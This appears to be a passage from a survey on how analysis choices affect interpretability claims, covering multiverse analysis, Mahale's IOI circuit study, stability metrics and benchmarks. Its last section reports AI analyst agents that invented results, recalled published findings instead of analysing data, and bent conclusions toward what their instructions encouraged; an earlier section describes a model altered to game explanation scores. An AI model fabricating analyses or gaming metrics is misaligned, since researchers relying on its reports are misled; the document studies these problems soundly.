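Most of the experiments described so far changed one or two choices at a time. They can show that a conclusion depends on a choice such as the ablation, but not how much it would vary among researchers who all made reasonable choices throughout. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to measure this variation by running an analysis under every defensible specification and reporting all the results. In August 2026, Mahale applied it to circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that two randomly chosen specifications usually led to different claims about the model.

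### Multiverse analysis in psychology

Psychologists have to process their raw data before they can test anything, for example by excluding some participants and sorting answers into categories. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that each combination of reasonable choices produces a different data set, which can give a different result.

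Steegen and colleagues used the example of a study of whether women's religiosity changes with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, and whether the change differs between single women and women in committed relationships. Slides by Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019), *increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*, give the original p-value for this difference as 0.012, well below the usual cutoff of 0.05. To get that number, the researchers had to decide which days count as high fertility and which women count as single. Steegen and colleagues concluded that analysing a single data set can be misleading.

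Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) proposed a closely related method in *Specification curve analysis*. Researchers list the justified specifications, run them all, and sort the estimates from smallest to largest. The plot shows the estimates as a rising curve, with marks underneath for the choices that produced each one. If all the marks for one choice are at the left end, that choice consistently gives low estimates.

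"Specification Curve Analysis" tests the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people than those with masculine names, using many combinations of defensible analysis choices. The number of combinations, or specifications, is the product of the number of options for each choice, so it grows quickly. Five choices had 2, 2, 2, 6 and 3 options, which makes 144 specifications, and two more choices about removing outlier storms brought the total to 1,728. The result depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

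Other findings are more stable. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a finding that news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 specifications gave a positive estimate, but for some of them the range of plausible values included zero, so the strength of the evidence depended on the choices the researchers varied.

Researchers disagree about whether to reduce a multiverse to a single number. Steegen and colleagues did not intend their method to produce one, but Simonsohn and colleagues included a joint statistical test of all the specifications. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn that the most common result in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other. The specifications are not a random sample, and how often a result appears depends partly on how many options the researcher listed for each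 choice.

### Flip rate and modal share

An interpretability claim is often a category, such as "this behaviour happens in the early layers", so there may be no estimates to sort into a curve. Mahale used two summary numbers instead. If N specifications produce a claim, and n_c of them produce claim c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

modal share = (largest n_c) / N

The flip rate is the share of specification pairs in which the two specifications lead to different claims. The modal share is the share of specifications that lead to the most common claim.

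Suppose six of ten specifications place a behaviour in the early layers and four place it in the late layers. Of the 45 possible pairs of specifications, 6 × 4 = 24 disagree, so the flip rate is 24/45, or 0.53. The modal share is 0.6. With only two possible claims, the flip rate can't go far above a half, but with more claims it can approach 1.

### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

Mahale did the study because of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions. Circuits are an obvious candidate for evidence in that documentation. A regulator would want to know whether two competent analysts who studied the same system with the same tool would file the same statement.

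Mahale preregistered a plan to vary seven choices, including the observable, the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the random seed. Crossing all the options gave 15,840 specifications. A fixed piece of code turned each circuit into a structured statement about the model, which included the layers where the behaviour mainly takes place and the circuit's size class.

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The flip rate was 73.2%, about what four almost equally common claims would give. The most common claim had a share of 41.1%, which, together with the flip rate, implies a share of between about 17% and 32% for the second most common. One of these two claims placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers.

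The circuits also had little in common, with a median overlap of 4% between pairs.

Agreeing on a standard observable would leave a lot of disagreement. The choice of observable was the most influential of the seven choices, but when Mahale compared only specifications with the same observable, the flip rate was still 59.4%. Mahale concludes that no single choice is responsible for the disagreement.

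### A criterion for filing a claim

Mahale also proposes a rule for when a claim is stable enough to file. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, with a citation for every option, and publishes the code that turns circuits into claims. This code can't be a language model, because the same circuit must always give the same claim. A claim passes at tolerance α if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

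With a tolerance of 10%, for example, at least 90% of the specifications must lead to the same claim. The IOI claim would pass only with a tolerance of about 59%, which regulators are unlikely to accept. The analyst must also report the flip rate and how many specifications failed under each option.

Under this rule, regulators don't have to decide which observable or ablation is correct. But the rule is vulnerable to the problem Linde, Sun and Chan describe. In the example with ten specifications, an analyst could add ten more that differ only in their random seed and all point to the early layers. The modal share would rise from 60% to 80% without any new evidence about the model. Requiring a citation for each option makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because many published papers use different seeds. A claim with a high modal share doesn't depend much on the listed choices, but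 it could still be wrong.

### How much of the disagreement is about size?

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the model. Since each claim included a size class, two circuits could lead to different claims even if they placed the behaviour in the same layers. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate dropped from 73.2% to 27.1%. This was still above Mahale's preregistered threshold.

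The 27.1% is itself an average of very different results. Mahale also gives flip rates for each size, along with the rates for random circuits with the same number of edges:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
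| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The average disagreement rate of 27% for same-size pairs is not typical of circuits of any particular size. More than half of these pairs are pairs of ten-edge circuits, and 45% of those disagree. Over a third are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, and none of those disagree. Without the two largest sizes, the average would be about 45%.

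The perfect agreement among the largest circuits is not very reassuring either, because a claim that any large set of edges would produce gives almost no information about IOI. Random circuits of those sizes also always lead to a single claim, probably because thousands of random edges are spread across the network in much the same way every time.

Up to 200 edges, the circuits that the searches found gave more stable claims than random circuits did, so the searches were finding something that different settings had in common. With the same weighting, the rates average about 42% for random circuits and 27% for the real ones. When Mahale pooled all the sizes, the random circuits looked more stable, because large random circuits always agree.

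For circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges, claims based on the real circuits were less stable than claims based on random ones. Large random samples resemble each other, whereas a search can concentrate its edges in different layers depending on its settings, so the stability of random circuits doesn't make them better explanations. The disagreement at these sizes seems to come from systematic effects of the settings rather than chance.

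Circuit size also makes the 4% median overlap hard to interpret. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits, so a ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one scores only 0.1%. Given the sizes in the table, about 47% of all possible pairs could not overlap by more than 4% even if the smaller circuit always lay entirely inside the larger one. If the median covers pairs of all sizes, it is weak evidence that the searches found unrelated parts of the model.

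The size of a circuit, however, results from the analyst's other choices, mostly the ablation and the corrupted prompts, so comparing only circuits of the same size removes part of the effect that Mahale set out to measure. For that reason, the 27% shouldn't be treated as the true figure and the 73% as an artefact. Two analysts working separately would probably get circuits of different sizes, so the 73% is more relevant to whether they would file the same statement. The 27% is more relevant to whether they would still disagree about the layers if their circuits were equally large.

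### Other weak points in the design

Just over half of the specifications, 52.3%, produced no claim, and some observables lost more specifications than others. These uneven losses can change the flip rate considerably. Suppose 100 specifications with one observable all lead to "early" and 100 with another all lead to "late". The flip rate is 50%. If 90 of the second group produce no claim, the flip rate drops to 17%, although the observables still disagree completely. Mahale fixed the rules in advance and didn't repair or reweight anything afterwards, which prevents cherry-picking but leaves the imbalance in place.

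Linde, Sun and colleagues argue that one purpose of a multiverse analysis is to show which combinations of choices don't work, because published papers usually leave them out. In Mahale's study, one of the seven documented search objectives in the software library didn't run on the library's own standard task. If we count "no claim" as an outcome, it is the most common one by far, and the leading claim's share falls from 41% to about 20%.

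**The rule for turning circuits into claims** is also a choice, but not one of the seven that Mahale varied. Splitting a category such as "early layers" in two can only raise the flip rate or leave it unchanged, while merging categories can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

The location of the IOI circuit is particularly hard to reduce to one category. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described runs from early layers to the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so any rule that assigns it to one part of the network has to ignore some of it. Two analysts could find largely the same heads, include slightly different numbers of edges at each end, and make claims that seem to contradict each other. A statement that listed each head's role might be more stable, but it would be much harder to produce automatically.

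Mahale included only options available in one software library, which excluded Li and Janson's optimal ablation, for example. Extra options can lower a flip rate if they mostly lead to the leading claim, so these exclusions don't justify Mahale's description of the flip rate as a lower bound. In the example with ten specifications, adding ten that all point to the early layers lowers the flip rate from 53% to 34%.

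*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) notes that any list of analyses made by hand reflects one analyst's idea of which ones are free of major errors. The study had AI agents propose analyses of survey data on immigration and support for welfare, which produced 4,392 specifications. Agents with opposing views made systematically different choices, so a longer list isn't necessarily more neutral. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that asking AI analysts to search for a particular kind of result shifted their conclusions far more than giving them different prior beliefs did. Screening the analyses for errors reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

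A list can also include choices that aren't defensible. Linde, Sun and Chan describe a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications, which seemed to show that many findings in the field were fragile. A critic objected that many of these specifications violated the assumptions of the statistical methods they used. Filtering out most of the unjustified specifications made the results more stable.

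Mahale's study is open to a similar objection. The smallest circuits, which had ten edges, chose the right name about 51% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-2 small gets over 99% right. A third of the specifications that produced a claim led to these ten-edge circuits. Each setting may come from a published implementation, but a competent analyst who saw that a circuit couldn't do the task would not base a claim on it. The flip rate among circuits that meet a minimum accuracy would better estimate how much competent analysts disagree.

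Mahale considers the use of only one model and one task the limitation most likely to change the result. A larger model has more layers and edges, which leaves more room for claims to differ, but its circuits might also be more or less stable for other reasons. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, using the same task and fewer random seeds. The registration specifies in advance which results would count as a failure to replicate. The replication had not been run when the paper came out, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

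### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded this about their copying circuits, which worked about equally well on common and rare words. Mahale tested the idea on the IOI circuits and rejected it.

The test compares two circuits prompt by prompt. They agree on a prompt if both get it right or both get it wrong. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but even unrelated circuits will often agree by chance, especially if both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

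κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than one would expect from how often each was right. Knowing which prompts one circuit got wrong gave almost no information about which ones the other got wrong.

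This is unsurprising for the smallest circuits. If two circuits both answer at random, they will agree about half the time and have a kappa near 0, whatever edges they contain. But random answers can't fully explain the low kappa, because it was between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, while accuracy rose to 95%.

When circuits are that accurate, kappa depends on a few errors. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right. By chance, they would agree on 90.5% of prompts. If they share one error, they agree on 92%, and kappa is 0.16. If they share all five, they agree on every prompt, and kappa is 1. A low kappa therefore shows that the circuits fail on different prompts. They may work differently, or they may work in the same way but be disturbed by different things, such as the values that replace the ablated edges.

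Mahale concluded from kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, that the IOI circuits were not interchangeable. Some of the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues call interchangeable score no higher on it. Their raw agreement looks quite different from Mahale's, with pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreeing on 78–93% of prompts. But these circuits were also much more accurate than many of Mahale's, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different frequency bands and near zero for circuits from the same band.

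Surprisingly, circuits found with the same kind of words share fewer errors than circuits found with different kinds. The scoring method may explain this. Two circuits found with the same kind of words always came from separately sampled sets of prompts, each with its own test prompts. If each circuit was scored on its own test prompts, their errors could not match up, and kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits. Scoring every pair on the same prompts would rule out this explanation.

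The two studies also mean different things by "interchangeable". Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly relied on average accuracy. Circuits found with one sample of prompts and tested on another from the same band had, on average for each model, 0.990 to 1.017 times their original accuracy. Mahale uses a stricter standard, which requires circuits to succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time can meet the first standard but not the second if they fail on different prompts, so the findings don't contradict each other.

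They also come from very different collections of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed for their main analysis and changed the words in the prompts, while Mahale varied the settings. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits with the same number of edges as those from ACDC, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, whereas the ACDC circuits recovered most of it. Circuits of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how well they work, and some of the disagreement in Mahale's data may come from comparing circuits that work with circuits that don't.

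Mahale also compared this prompt-by-prompt disagreement with the flip rate, to test whether the filed claims differ more than the circuits' behaviour does. With all sizes pooled, 73.2% of pairs led to different claims, but the circuits disagreed on only 39.7% of prompts. Mahale had predicted a gap of at least 10 percentage points, and the actual gap was 33. But the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten circuit sizes, and negative at five of those six. The two percentages are also on different scales, because two circuits that guess at random disagree on about half of the prompts, while the flip rate can go well above half when there are more than two possible claims.

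Neither study directly tested whether circuits found with different defensible settings carry out the same computation on IOI. One could test this by taking the IOI circuits that retain most of the model's accuracy, scoring them on the same prompts, and adding the edges found under only one setting to the edges all the circuits share, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with frequency bands. It would also help to score each circuit twice, using different replacement values for the ablated edges. If a circuit's errors on the two runs have a kappa of only 0.05, then a kappa of 0.03 between two different circuits is not evidence that they work differently.

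## How can researchers check and report dependence on their choices?

Few researchers can run 15,840 specifications, and most claims don't need that many. A few well-chosen alternatives would have exposed several of the reversals in earlier studies. Readers often can't tell what a conclusion depends on. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, reports that two people checked 30 papers in the field and found none with a section on those assumptions. They checked only the most visible parts of each paper, so some assumptions may appear elsewhere, but many readers would miss them there.

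### A procedure in six steps

1. Write the claim so that it names the observable, the partition and the intervention, and so that some possible result would refute it. "Head 9.9 matters for IOI" could survive almost any experiment. "Replacing head 9.9's output with its mean lowers the logit difference on IOI prompts by at least 0.5" could not.
2. List the defensible alternatives for each choice, and give a published source for each one.
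3. Before running anything, write down which alternatives should give the same answer if the claim is true, and which may differ.
4. Run the alternatives. Change one choice at a time by default, but cross the choices that may affect one another, such as the ablation and the corrupted prompts.
5. Run the same analysis where the claim should fail, for example on random circuits of the same size or on networks with random weights.
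6. Report every result, including the runs that crashed or gave no answer, and every departure from the plan.

Researchers are most likely to skip the third step. If they do, they can explain away any disagreement by saying afterwards that the conflicting alternative measured something else. This excuse is hard to challenge because it is sometimes true.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It gives the hypothetical example of a translation model in whose training texts all doctors are men and no other men appear. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron might detect doctors or men, and both readings predict the same activations on similar texts. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two readings, provided the researcher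 has stated beforehand what each predicts.

Mahale's study of IOI circuits is a good model for planning. Mahale fixed the analysis in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that neither result could be presented as a surprise. Mahale also logged each departure from the plan and whether it was decided before or after seeing the affected result. Drafting the extra abstract and keeping the log take almost no effort.

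The same study shows why researchers should report failed runs. Mahale planned to divide the specifications equally among four observables. Comprehensiveness lost 0.3% of its specifications, while the other three observables lost between 63% and 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%, which readers could not tell from the pooled result alone.

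### Testing the claim about induction heads

The claim "induction heads drive in-context learning" specifies a partition (attention heads, sorted by induction score) but no intervention, and "in-context learning" could refer to several observables. A testable version is that ablating the heads with the highest induction scores harms in-context learning more than ablating the same number of other heads.

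The table lists some defensible changes to the test, with the result one would expect from each if the broad claim were true. Nobody registered these predictions in advance.

| Choice | Alternative | Prediction | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference | Induction heads still matter most | Function vector heads matter more for accuracy, especially in larger models (Yin and Steinhardt) |
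| Tokens scored | Only tokens that copying could not predict | The early jump in the token-loss difference remains | The jump disappears (Şahin and colleagues) |
| Heads ablated | Spare the top function vector heads | Accuracy still falls more than with random heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters (Yin and Steinhardt) |
| Replacement value | Zero, or another head's output, instead of the mean | Same conclusion | Same conclusion about which heads matter for accuracy (Yin and Steinhardt) |
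| Type of intervention | Discourage induction during training instead of ablating heads afterwards | Few-shot accuracy falls clearly | 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model, on tasks that need more than copying (Şahin and colleagues) |
| Architecture | Models grown during training or with repeated layers | Induction heads matter most on both observables | They matter most only for the token-loss difference (Kapl and colleagues) |

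The broad claim fails when researchers measure few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. Changing the replacement value makes little difference, so a researcher who varied only the ablation would have found a stable result and missed the problem.

A narrower claim survives:

In models with more than 345 million and up to 7 billion parameters, mean-ablating the heads with the highest induction scores changes the token-loss difference in ordinary text more than mean-ablating function vector heads does. Each ablation spares the top heads of the other type.

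This is much less quotable. It specifies mean ablation because Yin and Steinhardt plotted results for the other two replacement values, zeros and other heads' outputs, only for few-shot accuracy. Two observables, two ways of choosing the heads and three replacement values make 12 combinations, and their plots seem to cover five. Researchers could test the other seven with existing models and data.

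The opposite claim, that induction heads don't matter for few-shot learning, would also be too broad, given the larger ablations by Kapl and colleagues.

### Putting a number on stability

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes stability among five things to evaluate. Two of the others are whether the proposed mechanism causes the behaviour and whether an explanation helps people predict the model. For small changes in settings, such as a threshold, the survey defines

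hyperparameter sensitivity = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

Lower sensitivity means a more stable result. If three settings give scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the range is 0.6 and the mean is 0.5, so the sensitivity (range divided by mean) is 1.2. Most people would call this result unstable, because the range is larger than the mean.

Dividing the range by the mean lets researchers compare results in different units, but the resulting sensitivity can be misleading when the mean is close to zero or negative. Scores of 0.31, 0.01 and −0.29 have a range of 0.6 and a mean of 0.01, so the sensitivity is 60. Lowering each score by another 0.01 makes the mean zero and the sensitivity undefined. Scores of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2 have the same range but a sensitivity of −1.2, which would count as extremely stable if a lower sensitivity always meant a more stable result.

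This matters in interpretability because a component's effect can be positive under one setting and negative under another. The formula is least informative in these cases, where stability is most in doubt.

The sensitivity also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 under three settings. The sensitivity is 0.1 / 0.55, or 0.18. If the researcher instead reports the same results as accuracy above chance, the scores are 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and the sensitivity is 2.

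The formula is therefore best used only for positive scores with a meaningful zero. For other scores, it is safer to report the lowest and highest values in their original units, along with the number of settings under which the conclusion holds. The formula also can't combine different observables, because a range between a logit difference of 3.56 and a probability of 0.49 is meaningless.

For random seeds, the survey recommends running the method several times and averaging the similarity between every pair of results:

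agreement across seeds = mean of similarity(run i, run j) over all pairs of different runs

An average overlap of 0.5 between pairs of runs can describe different situations. Three of four runs might find the same circuit while the fourth finds one with no edges in common, or every pair might have an overlap of 0.5. Reporting the overlap for each pair would distinguish these cases.

Seeds are easy to vary, but other choices may matter more. In Mahale's study, comparing only specifications with the same seed lowered the flip rate by about 0.1 percentage points, while comparing only those with the same observable lowered it by 13.8 points. The seed determined only which prompts were sampled, so other kinds of randomness might matter more. Still, high agreement across seeds is weak evidence that a finding would hold with another observable.

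The survey's third measure concerns rewording. For a component's effect on several paraphrases of one prompt,

paraphrase consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) / (mean of the squared effect)

Researchers then average this score over prompts. Effects of 1 and 3 on two paraphrases have a variance of 1 and a mean square of 5, so the consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Effects of 1 and −1 have a consistency of 0. This formula works better for effects that change sign, because its denominator, the mean square, is zero only if every effect is zero.

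The survey acknowledges that other measures may suit other cases and that any cutoff for "stable" may be arbitrary. It recommends reporting all five kinds of evaluation, including the unfavourable results.

### Two explanations of the same small networks

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for researchers to keep checking claims after publication. Their main example is a dispute about very small networks that learned to combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Given two reorderings of five objects, the network must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

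In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such a network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded instead that neurons work with sets of reorderings, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4, and help to rule out the sets that don't contain the answer.

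In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had correctly described properties of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The paper proposes an explanation that accounts for both teams' observations.

To test each explanation, they wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every possible input. A more complete explanation should allow a higher minimum or a faster proof. Across the 100 networks they trained, the program using the explanation based on sets never proved an accuracy above 0%. The program using their own explanation proved at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and ran about three times as fast as trying every input. It proved nothing useful for roughly half of the networks, many of which did not fit the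 explanation.

A proof of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the program assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Stander and colleagues had also supported their explanation with causal interventions. More troublingly, when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that they knew the explanation could not fit, the results went in the same direction. A test provides little support for an explanation if a false explanation can also pass it, which is why the procedure includes cases where the claim should fail.

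Lan and colleagues describe the two explanations as partially correct but impossible to compare because the methods were inconsistent. I think the problem was instead that the explanations were incomplete, since the second team had copied the first team's setup and both sets of observations held up. A test demanding enough for an incomplete explanation to fail helped reveal the gap, which measuring a different quantity might not have done.

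### Reviewing claims after publication

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished experiments, and attach them to particular claims. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums and private messages. They mention a forum comment about a retest of the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. The retest recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, a result that many readers of the original paper would never see.

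The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. Over time, users would turn common lessons into short guidelines that anyone could challenge. No one has tried any of this yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on users they don't have.

They also describe a fictional audit. A hospital wants to use a model that flags possible heart attacks, and researchers claim to have found the components that do this. The auditors check the prompts and the corruption, rerun the main experiments with new seeds, and get similar results. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recalculate the effects as a logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the supposedly important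 components have no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the study's central claim.

Reproducing the experiments did not expose the problem, because the auditors used the same observable as the original researchers. Whether the auditors were right to reject the claim depends on its wording, because a component that raises both labels' logits equally leaves the logit difference unchanged but could still matter if the model can output any word and the hospital acts only on "urgent". If the original researchers had named their observable in the claim, this would have been clear before the audit began.

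### Should everyone use the same measure?

The best argument for standard measures is that they make methods comparable. Mueller and colleagues created the benchmark MIB because researchers often tested new methods with ad hoc measures. MIB fixes the tasks and the corrupted prompts, and keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to that data.

MIB also removes the need to choose a single circuit size. It tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plots faithfulness against size. One of its two summary scores is the area between this curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and several methods scored 0.03 or less. Such a clear difference would be hard to establish from papers that each used their own tests.

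But a standard test can favour methods that resemble it. MIB evaluates circuits by replacing the ablated activations with values from corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues found that searches using the same kind of value did better than searches using means, as they had expected. They also tested the methods on a separate model that they had trained to perform IOI with a known circuit, and measured how well each method distinguished the correct edges from the others:

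| Search method | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP with corrupted-prompt values | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

By the standard score, EAP did far better with corrupted-prompt values than with means, but on the known circuit it did slightly better with means. Patching each edge gave the best score on GPT-2 small and the worst on the known circuit. The comparison is not decisive, because the two columns come from different models and the edges were patched on fewer examples, since that method is slow. But it does show that a good standard score doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right edges. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that "no choice of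 *m* is perfect", where *m* is the observable.

A standard measure also gives researchers something to optimise. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can go. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They studied explanations that highlight the words in a text that mattered most to a model's prediction, and two common scores for them:

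comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. The comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.3. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that recognised when words were missing from a text. On complete texts, the altered model gave the same predictions and explanations as before. When the detector detected that the highlighted words were missing, it set the confidence to zero, which in this example raises the comprehensiveness to 0.7.

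On real film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of one method from 0.18 to 0.89. It even worked for words highlighted at random:

| Explanations of film reviews | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| LIME, the best of the ordinary methods tested | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Random words, with the detector | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Hsia and colleagues showed that a score can rise without any improvement in the explanations. They had to alter the model deliberately to do this, so their result isn't evidence that anyone has inflated published scores. Circuit research faces a similar danger, because faithfulness tests also put models into states that don't occur in normal use.

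Researchers need a shared test to find out whether a new search method improves on an old one, but to support a claim about how a model works, they need to know whether the claim holds under other defensible tests. Mahale's results show that agreeing on a single observable isn't enough to establish this.

The field could standardise reporting with little risk. Lan and colleagues point to MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report about a type of gene experiment. An interpretability version could require researchers to report the six parts of the procedure and a score on a shared benchmark, while letting them choose their main measure. Lan and colleagues similarly argue that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, in response to the worry that the field is too young for standards.

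### Cost, weak specifications and shared flaws

Testing every combination of choices can take too much compute. Six choices with three options each make 3⁶, or 729, specifications. Changing one choice at a time takes only 13, the original plus two alternatives for each choice. Fully crossing two choices that are likely to interact adds four more, for a total of 17. Measuring extra observables adds almost no compute.

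Changing one choice at a time can miss unexpected interactions between choices. A reasonable compromise is to test every combination of choices on a small model, then test only the choices that mattered on the large one. This may still miss choices that matter only at scale. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, for instance, the two types of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

Another objection is that a long list of specifications will include bad ones, which can make a sound claim look fragile. Suppose nine of ten competent analyses support a claim, and a researcher adds ten bad ones, five of which support it. Support falls from 90% to 70%, although the evidence from the competent analyses has not changed.

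Researchers can guard against this by setting minimum standards in advance, such as a minimum accuracy for any circuit meant to explain a task. The standards must not refer to the conclusion. It is reasonable to exclude a circuit because it can't do the task, but not because it points to the late layers. Reporting the results with and without the excluded specifications lets readers judge whether the standards were fair.

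Agreement among measures can also mislead if they share a flaw. In the experiment with random highlights, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both improved, and both were misleading because they rely on texts with words missing, which a model can treat differently from complete ones. A third measure based on deleting words might well have agreed with them.

Researchers can include tests that would fail for different reasons. They may learn more from two such tests than from ten variations on a faithfulness score. For a circuit, they could check whether the search method recovers a known circuit in another model, or predict the result of an intervention that wasn't used to find the circuit.

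### Can AI agents make wide checks affordable?

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* provides some evidence, although its AI agents analysed ordinary datasets instead of neural networks. One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Organising such a study takes months or years. The AI study ran its agents 4,946 times on three datasets, with a limit of one hour per run.

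A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. In early trials, some agents recalled the published finding instead of analysing the data. An agent asked to test whether induction heads drive in-context learning might do the same, since its training data probably includes papers on the question.

The auditor could not remove the influence of the agents' instructions. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents explicitly encouraged to search for an analysis that supported it. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs by agents encouraged to look for support, compared with 21–23% of other runs.

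The auditor may have missed certain kinds of errors. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses, and that model's analyses had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. Those analyses may have been the best, or the auditor may have been less likely to detect the kinds of errors that Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself makes. An auditor based on a different model could help distinguish between these explanations.

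All four models date from 2025, so today's agents would probably make fewer outright errors. Biased instructions would still be a problem, because a more capable agent may also be better at finding a defensible analysis that gives the answer its user wants. If 100 agents produce sound analyses and 20 of them support a claim, a paper that reports only one of those 20 can mislead readers even if every detail is accurate.

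AI agents can make it much less work to check many alternatives, provided that researchers fix those alternatives, the predictions and the minimum standards before the agents start. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recommends publishing the full range of results and the prompts, as well as the code and data. In interpretability, the prompts also matter because an agent that chooses what to measure has made one of the choices that the check is supposed to test.
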